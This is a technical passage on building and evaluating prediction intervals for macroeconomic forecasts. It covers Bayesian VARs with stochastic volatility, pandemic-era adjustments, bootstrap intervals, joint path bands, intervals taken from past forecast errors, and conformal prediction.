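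The two-year results are weaker evidence, since the 88 overlapping forecasts span only eleven separate two-year windows. They also show that coverage alone can be misleading. A constant-variance VAR without the long-run prior covered 70.5% of funds-rate outcomes two years ahead, which is close to the nominal rate. But its forecasts were too high by 1.25 points on average, so 27.3% of the outcomes fell below the interval and only 2.2% above it. The interval was also too wide, which offset the effect of this bias on coverage.

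Even with stochastic volatility, one-quarter-ahead forecast errors for the funds rate remained strongly correlated over time. The test period also ended in the third quarter of 2008, just before the worst of the recession.

### The pandemic months

In April 2020 US payroll employment fell by about 15%, nearly 16 times the previous record fall for a single month. Fitting a constant-variance VAR to such extreme data shifts its coefficients or raises its estimated variance for every period, and either change distorts the forecasts. Carriero and colleagues fitted one to data through April 2020. Its median forecast for payroll growth in May was −136% at an annual rate (in logarithms, so a fall can exceed 100%). Its 68% band for growth a year ahead was at least 100 points wide.

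Stochastic volatility fixed the median forecast, which was −18%, but for a time it made the intervals even wider than those of the constant-variance model. The estimated volatility of payroll growth rose from below 10 to nearly 60 in April, and it was still about 20 when estimated with data through September. Because volatility follows a random walk in this model, the jump carried over to all future periods.

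Two groups proposed ways to treat the spike as mostly temporary:

- **Known dates.** Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, multiply the size of all shocks by a separate factor in March, April and May 2020 and let the factor decay after that. They estimated factors of about 17, 70 and 20. Dividing each month's data by its factor gives those months very little weight in estimating the coefficients.
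- **Estimated dates.** Carriero and colleagues let any month be an outlier, with shocks 2 to 20 times their normal size, and add fat-tailed shocks for smaller surprises. The model estimates when outliers occurred. Overall volatility in April 2020 came out even higher, at about 90, but its persistent part peaked near 12, so the intervals for later months were much narrower than with ordinary stochastic volatility.

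Lenza and Primiceri's model is easy to estimate because the date the pandemic began is known. But their data ended in May 2020, so they had to guess how fast the turbulence would fade, and they assumed a decay of about 20% a month. At that rate, shocks 20 times their normal size in May would still be 2.3 times normal a year later. The method of Carriero and colleagues needs no list of dates and can include future outliers in the predictive density. In forecasts from 1975 to 2017, it scored about as well as ordinary stochastic volatility at short horizons and up to 15% better two years ahead. These scores evaluate whole densities, and the paper's main results include no coverage rates.

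A simpler option is to delete the pandemic months. Lenza and Primiceri found that this gives sensible coefficients but makes the forecasts too precise, because the simulated shocks are then as small as before 2020. They wrote in the working paper that it "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they made the safer claim that it "may underestimate uncertainty". How much this matters depends on how quickly volatility returns to normal and how much more likely large shocks become. The Bank of England made a similar choice when it left pandemic errors out of its fan charts.

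### Coverage in recent tests

Recent studies have found some Bayesian intervals too narrow and others too wide. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) tests the inflation densities of several Bayesian VARs for the United States and the euro area, and finds them overconfident in most regions and at most horizons. Its test adds up the evidence against calibration as each outcome arrives, so it shows when the forecasts failed. They failed mainly during the financial crisis of 2008–2009 in the United States and the inflation surge of 2021–2022 in the euro area. For euro-area forecasts three months ahead, the test had rejected the calibration of one of the VARs by mid-2021. A conventional test of the whole US record, which ignores the order of the outcomes, did not reject calibration one month ahead.

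The drifting-coefficient models in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* can produce intervals that are too wide. Their 68% intervals had close to the right coverage mainly with two lags and at short horizons. With five lags, the standard model's 68% intervals for GDP growth covered 99% of outcomes two years ahead and averaged 5.5 points wide, compared with 1.7 points with two lags. A four-variable VAR has 84 coefficients with five lags and 36 with two. Each coefficient drifts on its own in this model, so every extra one adds uncertainty that accumulates over the forecast period. Tying the drifts together through a few common factors cut the width to about 4.2 points, but coverage was still 96%. The test period, 1980 to 2013, excludes the pandemic and the inflation that followed.

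Intervals can also be narrower and still well calibrated. *A dynamic copula model for probabilistic forecasting of non-Gaussian multivariate time series* (2025) compares a new model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts of 14 US series from 1985 to 2014 with those of a Bayesian VAR and another standard model. The new model's 95% intervals were the narrowest for every series, often by a wide margin, and their coverage was close to 95%.

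Studies of the years after 2020 report forecast scores but few coverage rates. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares 19 VARs, one of which uses Lenza and Primiceri's pandemic adjustment, on quarterly forecasts from the end of 2020 onwards. Different ways of modelling stochastic volatility changed the accuracy of point forecasts by less than 1%, but some gave better density scores than others.

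### What the 90% refers to

If the prior and the model are right, a Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the outcome, given the data. It follows that if we repeatedly drew parameters from the prior, simulated a data set and a future outcome from the model, and computed the interval, it would contain the outcome 90% of the time. But the real economy has one set of parameters, and for that set the coverage can be higher or lower than 90%.

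The economist from the growth example can illustrate this. The prior for mean growth is still 3% with a standard deviation of 0.5, there are 20 years of data, and the target is now average growth over the next 20 years. The 90% interval is the posterior mean ± 0.92. If many economists with the same prior each had their own 20 years of data, their intervals would have this coverage:

| True mean growth | Distance from prior mean | Coverage of the 90% interval |
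|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | none | 93% |
| 2.5% | 1 standard deviation | 90% |
| 2.0% | 2 standard deviations | 82% |
| 1.5% | 3 standard deviations | 69% |

Coverage averages exactly 90% when each true mean is weighted by its prior probability. Coverage above 90% for true means near 3% offsets coverage below 90% for those further away. With a flat prior, the interval would be the sample average ± 1.04 and would cover 90% whatever the true mean was, but Bayesian probability and coverage rarely agree exactly outside simple models.

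*Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation, although for coefficients rather than forecasts. The prior shrinks the estimated effects of network neighbours on each other towards zero. When the true effect was zero, the 95% interval contained it more than 99% of the time. For nonzero effects, coverage was only 80% with 20 time periods but rose to 93% with 160, as the data increasingly outweighed the prior.

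In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) see this kind of undercoverage as a potential drawback of Bayesian intervals for long-run averages, and widen the intervals until coverage is at least 90% for every parameter value they consider.

Bayesians reply that this is the wrong standard. A forecaster has to make a decision now with one data set. Coverage under parameter values that the data have made very unlikely, or averaged over data sets that never occurred, is of little use for that decision. A forecaster who reports 90% posterior probability would also never give the kind of useless interval that Bob gave a quarter of his patients in the previous section.

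The reply is convincing when people agree on the prior or have enough data that the prior makes little difference. With 20 years of growth averaging 2%, the economist with the 3% prior gives an interval of 1.5% to 3.4% for the next 20 years, while a colleague with a flat prior gives 1.0% to 3.0%. Both are correct 90% intervals in the Bayesian sense, and the data can't settle which prior was better. Someone who relies on a published interval but doesn't share the forecaster's prior has good reason to ask how the interval would perform if that prior were wrong. An institution that publishes forecasts every quarter can also check its stated probabilities against outcomes, whichever interpretation of probability it uses.

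### Priors about the long run

The prior matters more at longer horizons, because VAR forecasts gradually settle at the long-run averages that the model implies. Clark therefore put a prior directly on those averages. For growth, it had a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 points, depending on the estimation sample. With constant variances and 20 years of data, inflation forecasts two years ahead made without this prior had a typical error 79% larger than a simple benchmark's, and those made with it had one 4% larger. But the prior did little to improve coverage, which came close to 70% only when he added stochastic volatility.

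Lenza and Primiceri's list of standard priors includes a "Prior for the Long Run", which they developed with Domenico Giannone in 2019. It uses economic theory about which variables should move together over long periods, such as consumption and output, and which combinations of them should return to a stable level. The three evaluated it on the accuracy of point forecasts, which does not show whether intervals built with it have the right coverage.

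## How are bootstrap intervals built, and what do they repair?

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. It needs no prior and does not assume that shocks are normal. Like Bayesian simulation, it produces thousands of possible futures with different coefficients. The forecaster gets these coefficients by re-estimating the model on artificial histories, and draws the shocks from the model's past errors.

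### Resampling the residuals

Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, give the version that most forecasters now use. For an autoregression with p lags and T observations, it works like this:

1. Estimate the coefficients and compute the residuals, which are the differences between each observation and the value the model predicted for it.
2. Subtract the average residual from all of them, so that the simulated shocks don't push the series up or down. Then multiply by √((T − p)/(T − 2p)). Least squares picks the coefficients that make the residuals small, so they tend to be smaller than the true shocks.
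3. Generate an artificial history as long as the real one. Start from p initial values, draw shocks at random from the pool of residuals (the same one can come up twice) and feed them through the estimated equation.
4. Re-estimate the coefficients on the artificial history.
5. Simulate the future with these new coefficients and newly drawn residuals, starting from the actual last p observations.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and take percentiles. With 999 repetitions, the 90% interval runs from the 50th smallest simulated value to the 50th largest.

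This example of one repetition uses far fewer data than anyone should use in practice. Suppose GDP growth over six quarters, measured as a deviation from its mean, was 1, −1, −2, 0, 2, 2. In an AR(1) model, the least-squares estimate of φ is the sum of the products of neighbouring values divided by the sum of squares of the first five values, which is 5/10 = 0.5. The residuals are −1.5, −1.5, 1, 2 and 1, and their average is 0.2. Subtracting that average from each residual and multiplying the results by √(5/4) gives the pool of shocks, −1.9, −1.9, 0.9, 2.0 and 0.9.

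Suppose the first five draws from the pool are 0.9, −1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 2.0. Starting from 1, the equation with φ = 0.5 gives the artificial history 1, 1.4, −1.2, 0.3, 1.05, 2.53. Least squares on this history estimates φ as 0.416. The simulated future then starts from the last actual value, 2. If the next two draws are 0.9 and −1.9, growth next quarter is 0.416 × 2 + 0.9 = 1.73, and growth the quarter after is 0.416 × 1.73 − 1.9 = −1.18. Another repetition would have a different φ and different shocks.

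A forecaster can save time by skipping steps 3 and 4 and using φ = 0.5 in every simulated future. This still produces a plug-in interval, but its shocks follow the distribution of the actual residuals instead of a normal distribution.

### Why histories once ran backwards

The artificial history in the example ended at 2.53, but the real one ended at 2. In 1990 the statisticians Lori Thombs and William Schucany wanted every artificial history to end with the actual last observations, because the forecast depends on them. An equation that runs forwards can't guarantee this, so they ran the model backwards. For an AR(1), that means starting from the last value and generating each earlier one from the one after it:

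y(t) = φ·y(t+1) + e(t)

This takes more computing and works only for models that have a backward form, which models with changing volatility usually lack. Also, when the true shocks aren't normal, the backward errors e(t) are uncorrelated but not independent, so drawing them at random one by one ignores their dependence.

Pascual and his co-authors showed that the artificial histories can end anywhere. These histories are used to measure how much the estimated coefficients vary from sample to sample, so only the simulated future has to start from the actual last observations. The paper proves that, at any fixed horizon, the simulated distribution approaches the true one as the sample grows. The proof does not cover horizons that grow with the sample, which is the relevant case for forecasts decades ahead.

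In simulations, the forward method did at least as well as the backward one. One experiment built 80% intervals three periods ahead for a persistent series with two lags and normal shocks. With 25 observations, the forward intervals covered 73.3% of outcomes on average and the backward ones 70.1%. With 100 observations, they covered 78.3% and 77.6%. The paper suggests that fixing the last observations makes the estimated coefficients more variable, which could explain the small difference.

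### Skewed shocks in small samples

The bootstrap could improve on the textbook interval by capturing the shape of the shocks and by accounting for parameter uncertainty. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz, in *Effects of parameter estimation on prediction densities* (2001), separated these two effects by comparing the plug-in interval with normal shocks, a bootstrap that keeps the coefficients fixed, and the full bootstrap. In one experiment the shocks came from an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of zero. Such a shock is never more than one standard deviation below the mean but is sometimes three or four above it. Unemployment has a similar asymmetry, since it rises quickly in recessions and falls slowly afterwards.

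The table shows the average coverage, in per cent, of the 95% intervals one period ahead. The figures in parentheses are the shares of outcomes below and above the interval, each of which should be 2.5.

| Observations | Plug-in, normal shocks | Bootstrap, fixed coefficients | Full bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.0 (0.6 / 6.4) | 89.5 (6.3 / 4.1) | 93.3 (2.8 / 3.9) |
| 50 | 94.1 (0.0 / 5.8) | 90.9 (5.2 / 3.9) | 94.3 (2.2 / 3.5) |
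| 100 | 94.4 (0.0 / 5.6) | 93.1 (3.6 / 3.2) | 94.9 (2.0 / 3.1) |

The plug-in interval has about the right total coverage, but nearly all its misses are above the interval, and more data don't help. A normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way. An exponential shock exceeds 1.96 with probability e^(−2.96), or 5.2%, and never falls below −1, so the part of the interval below −1 contains no outcomes. The correct interval runs from −0.97 to 2.69 and is shorter than the normal one, 3.66 against 3.92. For anyone who mainly fears a rise in unemployment, the risk of an outcome above the upper limit is about twice what the plug-in interval implies.

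The fixed-coefficient bootstrap produces intervals with the right shape, but they cover too few outcomes in small samples. Exponential shocks are most common close to their lower limit, so many outcomes fall below the interval if a slightly wrong coefficient places its lower end a little too high. The full bootstrap spreads out the lower end and largely removes the problem. Part of the undercoverage may also come from the 2001 procedure, which centred the residuals without rescaling them.

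With normal shocks, the full bootstrap did no better than the plug-in formula. Both covered 92.7% of outcomes at 25 observations, a result the paper calls surprising. With symmetric but fat-tailed shocks and 100 observations, the plug-in 80% intervals were too wide and covered 86% of outcomes, compared with 79.6% for the full bootstrap. At higher coverage levels, fat tails instead make normal intervals too narrow.

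The full bootstrap's coverage can also fall well below the nominal level. In the 2004 simulations, the persistent two-lag series had rare large upward jumps. With 25 observations, 95% intervals three periods ahead covered 87.5% with the plug-in formula and 87.8% with the bootstrap. The bootstrap barely improved coverage, but its misses were split almost evenly (6.3% below and 6.0% above), whereas the plug-in interval's misses were mostly above (10.2%).

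How much the bootstrap's corrections matter for a real macroeconomic series depends on its shocks and length. Pascual and his co-authors fitted a seasonal model to 165 months of Italian industrial production, after removing several outliers, and forecast the next 24 months. The residuals were close to normal, and the bootstrap and plug-in intervals were nearly identical.

### Correcting the bias in persistent series

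The undercoverage is worse when a series is highly persistent, because least squares tends to underestimate φ. For an AR(1) with an estimated mean and T observations, a standard approximation to the bias is −(1 + 3φ)/T. With φ = 0.97 and 100 observations, the average estimate is about 0.93. The ordinary bootstrap adds to the bias because it generates its artificial histories with φ = 0.93, and least squares underestimates that too, so the re-estimated coefficients average about 0.89. At forty steps ahead, with shocks of standard deviation 1, the half-width of a 90% interval is 6.5 for φ = 0.97, 4.5 for 0.93 and 3.7 for 0.89. The bootstrap interval can therefore be narrower than the plug-in interval, even though it was meant to allow for parameter uncertainty.

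Kilian's *Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Impulse Response Functions* (1998) proposed using the bootstrap twice. The first round measures the bias. If histories generated with 0.931 give re-estimates that average 0.893, the bias is about −0.038, and subtracting it from the original estimate gives 0.969. In the second round, the forecaster generates histories with the corrected coefficient and corrects each re-estimate in the same way. If a correction would push a coefficient to 1 or beyond, the forecaster shrinks it until the series is stationary again. In the example, the corrected coefficient gives a half-width of 6.4 at forty steps, close to the correct 6.5.

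Kilian devised this for impulse responses, which trace how a shock to one variable affects the others over time. Kim (2001), in *Bootstrap-after-Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models*, applied it to forecasts. Kim's simulations showed that standard bootstrap intervals and intervals from large-sample formulas were often much too narrow, especially when φ was at or near 1, and that the corrected intervals did better in small samples. The second round needs more repetitions than the first because it estimates the tails, and Kim's software defaults to 200 in the first round and 500 in the second. Clements and Taylor (2001), in *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models*, also used the bootstrap to allow for parameter uncertainty and reduce bias.

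*Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series* (Clements and Kim, 2007) compares the bootstrap correction with two other estimators of persistence, Roy–Fuller and Andrews–Chen. All three gave better intervals than the uncorrected bootstrap, and Roy–Fuller was generally the best. But these corrections address only bias, the error in the average estimate. A single sample of 100 observations can still give an estimate far from the truth, and with the stationarity adjustment the method in effect assumes that φ is below 1. If the series is really a random walk, the half-width at forty steps should be 10.4.

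### Changing volatility

The residual bootstrap draws each shock independently from the same pool, so it assumes constant volatility. To relax this, a forecaster can resample from a GARCH model, in which the variance of each period's value depends on what happened the period before:

σ²(t) = ω + α·y²(t−1) + β·σ²(t−1)

Here σ² is the variance, and ω, α and β are coefficients. A large move in either direction raises the variance for a while. Economists use GARCH mostly for financial returns, but also for inflation and interest rates. Unlike in the stochastic volatility models of the previous section, the variance has no shocks of its own, so the coefficients and past data determine the next period's variance exactly.

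Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2005) extended their method to series whose volatility changes over time in *Bootstrap prediction for returns and volatilities in GARCH models*. They divide each residual by its estimated standard deviation before resampling. They start each simulated future from the recent volatility of the actual series, recomputed with the re-estimated coefficients.

For forecasts of the series itself, allowing for parameter uncertainty made little difference. With normal shocks and 300 observations, 95% intervals one step ahead covered 94.5% of outcomes whether or not the coefficients were re-estimated. The shape of the shocks mattered more. With fat-tailed shocks, normal 99% intervals covered 97.7% of outcomes, the fixed-coefficient bootstrap 98.4%, and the full bootstrap, which re-estimates the coefficients, 98.6%. Re-estimation had a clear advantage only when the shocks were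 strongly skewed. In that case, coverage at 300 observations was 99.0% with re-estimation and 97.6% without it, and the gap shrank in longer samples.

With 300 observations, nominal 95% intervals for volatility two steps ahead had 91.5% coverage when the bootstrap re-estimated the coefficients and only 57.9% when it didn't. Without re-estimation, coverage reached only 77.5% even with 3,000 observations. On Madrid stock-market data, the one-day-ahead volatility intervals covered much less than their nominal rate even with re-estimation. The paper attributes this shortfall to the GARCH model itself, in which the next day's variance is more predictable than it is in reality.

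Chudý and colleagues used the result for returns to justify skipping re-estimation in their long-horizon backtests, since it takes a lot of computing for a small gain. The result is weak support for this, because the simulated series had a known mean of zero and no persistence apart from its volatility, and the longest horizon was 20 steps. In forecasts of average growth over 25 years, the uncertain mean and persistence are a large part of the problem.

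### Forecasts from many predictors

Forecasters who have a hundred or more economic series often summarise them by a few factors, which are weighted averages that capture movements many series share, such as the business cycle. They then regress next quarter's inflation, for example, on this quarter's factors. Because the factors are estimates, they add another source of error. Theorists have shown that forecasters can ignore this error when the number of series is large compared with the square root of the number of periods. With 319 quarters the square root is about 18, so 130 series is large enough but 20 is not.

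A factor estimated from a small panel is a noisy measure of the true factor, and noise in a predictor biases its regression coefficient, usually towards zero. Gonçalves, Perron and Djogbenou (2016), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models*, account for this by resampling both stages. The forecaster generates an artificial panel from the estimated factors and resampled errors, extracts the factors again, and re-estimates the forecasting equation on them. The differences between the new coefficients and those used to generate the data then include the effect of noise in the factors. The method reduces the bias in small panels, even when the shocks are normal, and allows for non-normal shocks.

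Forecasts more than one period ahead need another change to the bootstrap, because their errors overlap and are correlated. Djogbenou, Goncalves and Perron (2015), in *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation*, preserve this correlation by keeping the residuals in order and multiplying them by random numbers that are either shared by neighbouring residuals or correlated over time. In their simulations this improved the coverage of confidence intervals for the coefficients, which are easier to cover than future values because their errors average out over the sample.

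### What resampling can't supply

The simulated futures come from the fitted model, so if the model is wrong, they are all wrong in the same way. For example, a linear autoregression fitted to interest rates has no lower limit, so when rates are close to zero, many of its simulated paths fall far below zero, however often the forecaster re-estimates the coefficients. Pascual and his co-authors listed uncertainty about the model's specification as an open question at the end of their 2001 paper. Earlier bootstrap methods had dealt with a narrow version of this problem, in which the forecaster knows that an autoregression is right but not how many lags it has.

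Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino (2012), in *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts*, assume that the forecaster's model is only an approximation and that outsiders may not know what it is. The Federal Reserve, for example, doesn't publish the model behind its staff forecasts, so outsiders can't resample from it. In the paper's simulations, intervals based on past forecast errors perform much better when the model is wrong.

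The bootstrap also cannot simulate a shock larger than the largest rescaled residual in its pool. The fall in US payroll employment in April 2020 was far larger than any earlier one-month fall, so a bootstrap based on data through March would have given it a probability of zero. Once April 2020 is in the pool, the probability is positive but arbitrary. With 730 months of data, each simulated month has a 1 in 730 chance of drawing that shock, so about 1.6% of one-year paths and 15% of ten-year paths would include it. These figures depend on the length of the sample and are almost no guide to how often pandemics happen. The April shock also makes the re-estimation step less reliable, because about 37% of the artificial histories would miss it altogether and the rest would include it once or several times, at random dates.

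Independent draws also spread the large shocks of 1974 or 2008 evenly over calm and turbulent periods. Forecasters can keep large shocks clustered by resampling blocks of neighbouring values, a method they use mainly for long-run averages.

### Covering the whole path

The intervals described so far each cover a single future date, as the bands of a fan chart do. If a central bank publishes 90% intervals for inflation in each of the next eight quarters and the forecast errors are independent, the probability that all eight intervals contain the actual values is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With the usual positive correlation between errors, the probability is between 43% and 90%.

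The simplest remedy is to widen each interval. By Bonferroni's inequality, the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the intervals' separate miss probabilities. To keep the total at 10% over eight quarters, the forecaster gives each interval a miss probability of 1.25%. With normal errors, each interval then extends 2.50 standard deviations each way instead of 1.64, and the band contains the whole path at least 90% of the time, whatever the correlation. Independent errors would require only 2.48 standard deviations, and perfectly correlated errors only 1.64. The Bonferroni band is therefore wider than necessary when errors are strongly correlated, as they often are for inflation or unemployment.

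Òscar Jordà and Massimiliano Marcellino proposed in 2010 to use the correlation directly. Their method measures the distance between each possible path and the forecast path, allowing for the correlation between errors, and keeps the paths within a certain distance. It assumes normal errors. The paths it keeps form an ellipsoid, which a fan chart can't show, so a rectangular band has to replace it, and the coverage depends on which rectangle is chosen. With two quarters and independent standard normal errors, the 90% region is a circle with a radius of 2.15. A square that just fits inside it allows ±1.52 in each quarter and contains both outcomes only 76% of the time. A square drawn around it allows ±2.15 and contains them 94% of the time. The square with exactly 90% coverage allows ±1.95.

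Wolf and Wunderli (2012), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, get the rectangle directly from simulated paths. For each path, they divide the forecast error at every horizon by its standard error and record the largest absolute value. The band at each horizon is the forecast plus or minus c standard errors, where c is the 90th percentile of these largest values. By construction, about 90% of the simulated paths stay inside the band at every horizon. The method doesn't require assuming normality or working out the correlations, because the paths already reflect the shape of the errors and their correlation. Breitung (2012), in *Bootstrapping joint prediction regions*, a discussion of the method for a Bundesbank workshop, called it the "most reliable procedure so far".

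Akram and colleagues, who rank simulated paths in much the same way to build their joint bands, cite Wolf and Wunderli's finding that bands based on normality understate the uncertainty when the errors aren't normal. But a bootstrap band still depends on the model behind it, and Jordà and his co-authors found that a wrong model harms the coverage of whole paths more than that of single dates. The harm to whole paths is also harder to detect, because each forecast gives one hit or miss for the whole path, and ten years of quarterly data contain only five eight-quarter paths without overlap.

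Many users don't need a joint band. An employer whose wage contract depends on inflation in December 2027 needs an interval for that one date, and a joint band would be much too wide. If errors are independent, a band that covers all eight quarters 90% of the time covers each quarter 98.7% of the time. Ordinary intervals may also be enough for someone who can tolerate an occasional miss. Under independence, eight 90% intervals have an 81% chance of at most one miss and a 96% chance of at most two.

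A joint band is the right choice when a single breach at any date would cause damage. A borrower whose loan falls due if its earnings drop below a threshold in any of the next eight quarters needs the probability that earnings stay above it in all eight. Jordà and his co-authors give the example of a central bank that sets interest rates by comparing inflation with its target over the next eight quarters, and cares more about the overall trajectory than about any single quarter. If the bank also watches growth and unemployment, it has three variables over eight quarters, or 24 intervals, and 24 independent 90% intervals all hold only 8% of the time.

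## Can past forecast errors supply the interval without a model of the economy?

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts can build an interval without modelling the economy. The forecaster collects the errors that a source made at the same horizon in earlier years, then adds and subtracts a percentile of those errors from the source's new forecast. The method applies whether the forecast came from equations or a committee's judgment, so outsiders can build intervals around forecasts from the Federal Reserve or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Past errors also include the effects of badly estimated coefficients, wrong models and changes in the economy, which a plug-in interval leaves out. The interval has the right coverage only if future errors resemble past ones.

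### Intervals for the G7 from IMF forecasts

Becker and colleagues built such intervals for GDP growth and inflation in the G7 countries from the forecasts the IMF has published every spring and autumn since 1990. For each country, variable and horizon, they sort the absolute errors of the last 11 years. The 6th smallest error is the half-width of the 50% interval, and the 9th smallest is the half-width of the 80% interval.

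Suppose the 11 errors for growth, in percentage points, were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.9 and 6.0, and the IMF now forecasts 1.5%. The 80% interval is 1.5 ± 1.3. The error of 6.0 might come from a pandemic year, but the interval would be the same if that error had been 2.0. An interval that assumes normal errors and uses their root mean square would have a half-width of 2.6 with that year in the sample and 1.1 without it, so the forecaster would have to decide whether to keep that year.

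Absolute errors produce symmetric intervals. Becker and colleagues also tried keeping the signs, which lets an interval extend further on the side where past outcomes fell, but 11 errors are too few to estimate this asymmetry reliably. For example, the IMF overestimated US inflation for most of the 1990s, so the signed intervals for the following years lay mostly below its forecasts, and inflation was often above those intervals. From 2001 to 2012, the period used to choose the settings, nominal 80% intervals covered 64% to 76% of outcomes with absolute errors and 54% to 70% with signed errors, depending on the variable and horizon.

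Over 2013–2023, a period not used to choose the settings, the IMF-based intervals had close to nominal coverage overall. For growth, they tended to have better Winkler scores than intervals from an autoregression and a Bayesian VAR. For inflation, the scores were similar except at the shortest horizon, where the IMF-based intervals did best. Differences were statistically significant in only 4 of 24 comparisons, all for growth at the longer horizons and all in favour of the IMF-based intervals.

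Coverage was much worse in 2020–2023. Of 25 outcomes for inflation in the year after a spring forecast, the IMF-based 80% intervals contained six and the 50% intervals contained none. The 80% intervals from the Bayesian VAR's own predictive density contained 20. Even if all 49 IMF-based 80% intervals for 2013–2019 had contained the outcome, coverage at this horizon over the full 11 years would be only 74%. Average coverage could therefore come close to 80% only if the intervals almost never missed before 2020, which suggests that they were too wide in the calm years and far too narrow afterwards.

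The method's resistance to outliers explains part of this. The 80% interval is set by the 9th smallest of 11 errors, which is the third largest, so it takes about three bad years to widen fully. This slow response helped with growth, where the extreme errors of 2020 did not recur, but not with inflation, where large errors came in successive years. Becker and colleagues have since published their intervals in real time and committed to a fixed plan for evaluating them in 2029.

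### Forecasts for a fixed calendar year

Many institutions publish forecasts for a calendar year at irregular dates. A forecast for 2027 made in January 2026 is much less certain than one made in November 2027, and there may be hardly any past errors from forecasts made exactly as long before the end of the target year. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, collected 1,307 forecasts of German GDP growth that ten institutions made for the years 1991 to 2022. They were made at 525 different distances from the end of the target year, which leaves about 2.5 errors per distance. Krüger and Plett therefore estimate the spread of the errors as a smooth function of distance, so the estimate at each distance also uses errors from nearby distances.

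The shape of this function follows from how statisticians measure annual growth, which compares average GDP in one year with average GDP in the year before. Growth in the first week of the target year affects nearly all of the comparison and has a weight of 1. The weights fall in both directions, to 1/52 at the start of the previous year and at the end of the target year. News in the middle of this two-year span therefore removes most of the uncertainty. In the German data the typical error is nearly flat beyond about 80 weeks, falls steadily between 70 and 20 weeks, and is nearly flat again in the last ten. Krüger and Plett's simplest model assumes normal errors with this standard deviation at a distance of h weeks:

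σ(h) = θ₁ / (1 + e^(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃))

Here θ₁ is the ceiling on the standard deviation for distant forecasts, θ₂ is the distance at which the standard deviation is half that ceiling, and θ₃ controls how gradual the change is. Another version drops the formula and the normal distribution, and assumes only that errors are symmetric and that their absolute size tends to grow with distance. A third version also drops the assumption of symmetry.

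With the symmetric version, the 80% interval for a German growth forecast made in mid-September is ±0.34 points for the current year and ±2.01 points for the next. News reports often give the two forecasts side by side, as if they were equally reliable.

Krüger and Plett also tested the methods on 320 forecasts each of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants also give their own probabilities. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell inside nominal 80% intervals.

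| | German growth | US growth | US inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, formula for spread | 79.1 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Symmetric errors, no formula | 79.3 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| No symmetry, no formula | 78.4 | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| Survey participants' probabilities | – | 85.9 | 85.9 |

The participants' intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes, but for inflation they were about 70% wider than the symmetric version's. Their Winkler scores were worse for both variables.

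These tests are easier than real forecasting because Krüger and Plett computed the intervals for each year from the errors of all other years, including later ones. They did this because the records are short. An interval for 2008 could draw on the errors of 2009 and 2020. The German sample contains 1,307 forecasts but only 32 outcomes, and all forecasts for the same year are affected by the same shocks.

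### Choosing the right error from the list

Conformal prediction gives an exact rule for choosing which past absolute error to use as the interval's half-width. It requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent errors from one distribution satisfy this. If 19 past errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next absolute error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 (ignoring ties). It is no larger than the 18th smallest past absolute error with probability 18/20, so using that error as the half-width gives exactly 90% coverage.

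With n past errors and nominal coverage 1 − α, the half-width is the k-th smallest absolute error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1/(n + 1) higher. The errors need not be normally distributed, and the forecasts can be bad, although bad forecasts make the intervals wide. A 90% interval needs at least nine errors to be bounded. With eight, k is 8.1 rounded up to 9, and there is no ninth error. Nine years are enough for forecasts one year ahead, but nine errors without overlap would take 225 years for forecasts of 25-year averages.

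By this rule, the 9th smallest of 11 errors in the IMF forecasts gives an interval with 75% coverage (9/12), rather than 80%. The conformal interval would use the 10th smallest error and cover 83%. The shortfall from 80% to 75% may account for part of the undercoverage in 2001–2012. The 50% interval is exact, since the 6th smallest error gives 6/12.

The errors must come from data that the forecaster didn't use to fit the model, because a model's errors on its own sample are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Published forecasts already meet this condition. A forecaster with a model can fit it on one part of the data and compute the errors on another, as in split conformal prediction.

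The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of past errors the forecaster might have had. With 19 independent errors, the true coverage of a given forecaster's interval has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points and is below 80% in about 8% of cases.

### When the order of the data matters

Economic forecast errors are rarely exchangeable. Large errors cluster in crises, inflation was much harder to forecast in 2021–2023 than in the decade before, and the same shocks affect forecasts for neighbouring periods. Oancea simulated a series whose level suddenly jumps by four standard deviations while its volatility rises by 80%. Split conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% covered only 52% of outcomes after the break. About four-fifths of the errors used to build them came from before it. When the relationship between the series and its predictors drifted, coverage fell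 to 42%.

A weaker assumption than exchangeability is stationarity, under which neighbouring values can depend on each other but their joint distribution stays the same over time. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, show that a conformal method is still valid in this case as the sample grows. Their target is the average of many models' forecasts. Standard formulas struggle with such averages because every model may be wrong and the weights often depend on the same data as the coefficients. The procedure is:

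1. Pick a candidate value for the next outcome and add it to the data as if it had happened.
2. Re-estimate all the models and their weights on the enlarged data, and compute the error for every period.
3. Keep the candidate unless its error is among the largest 10%.
4. Repeat this for many candidates. The values that remain form the 90% interval.

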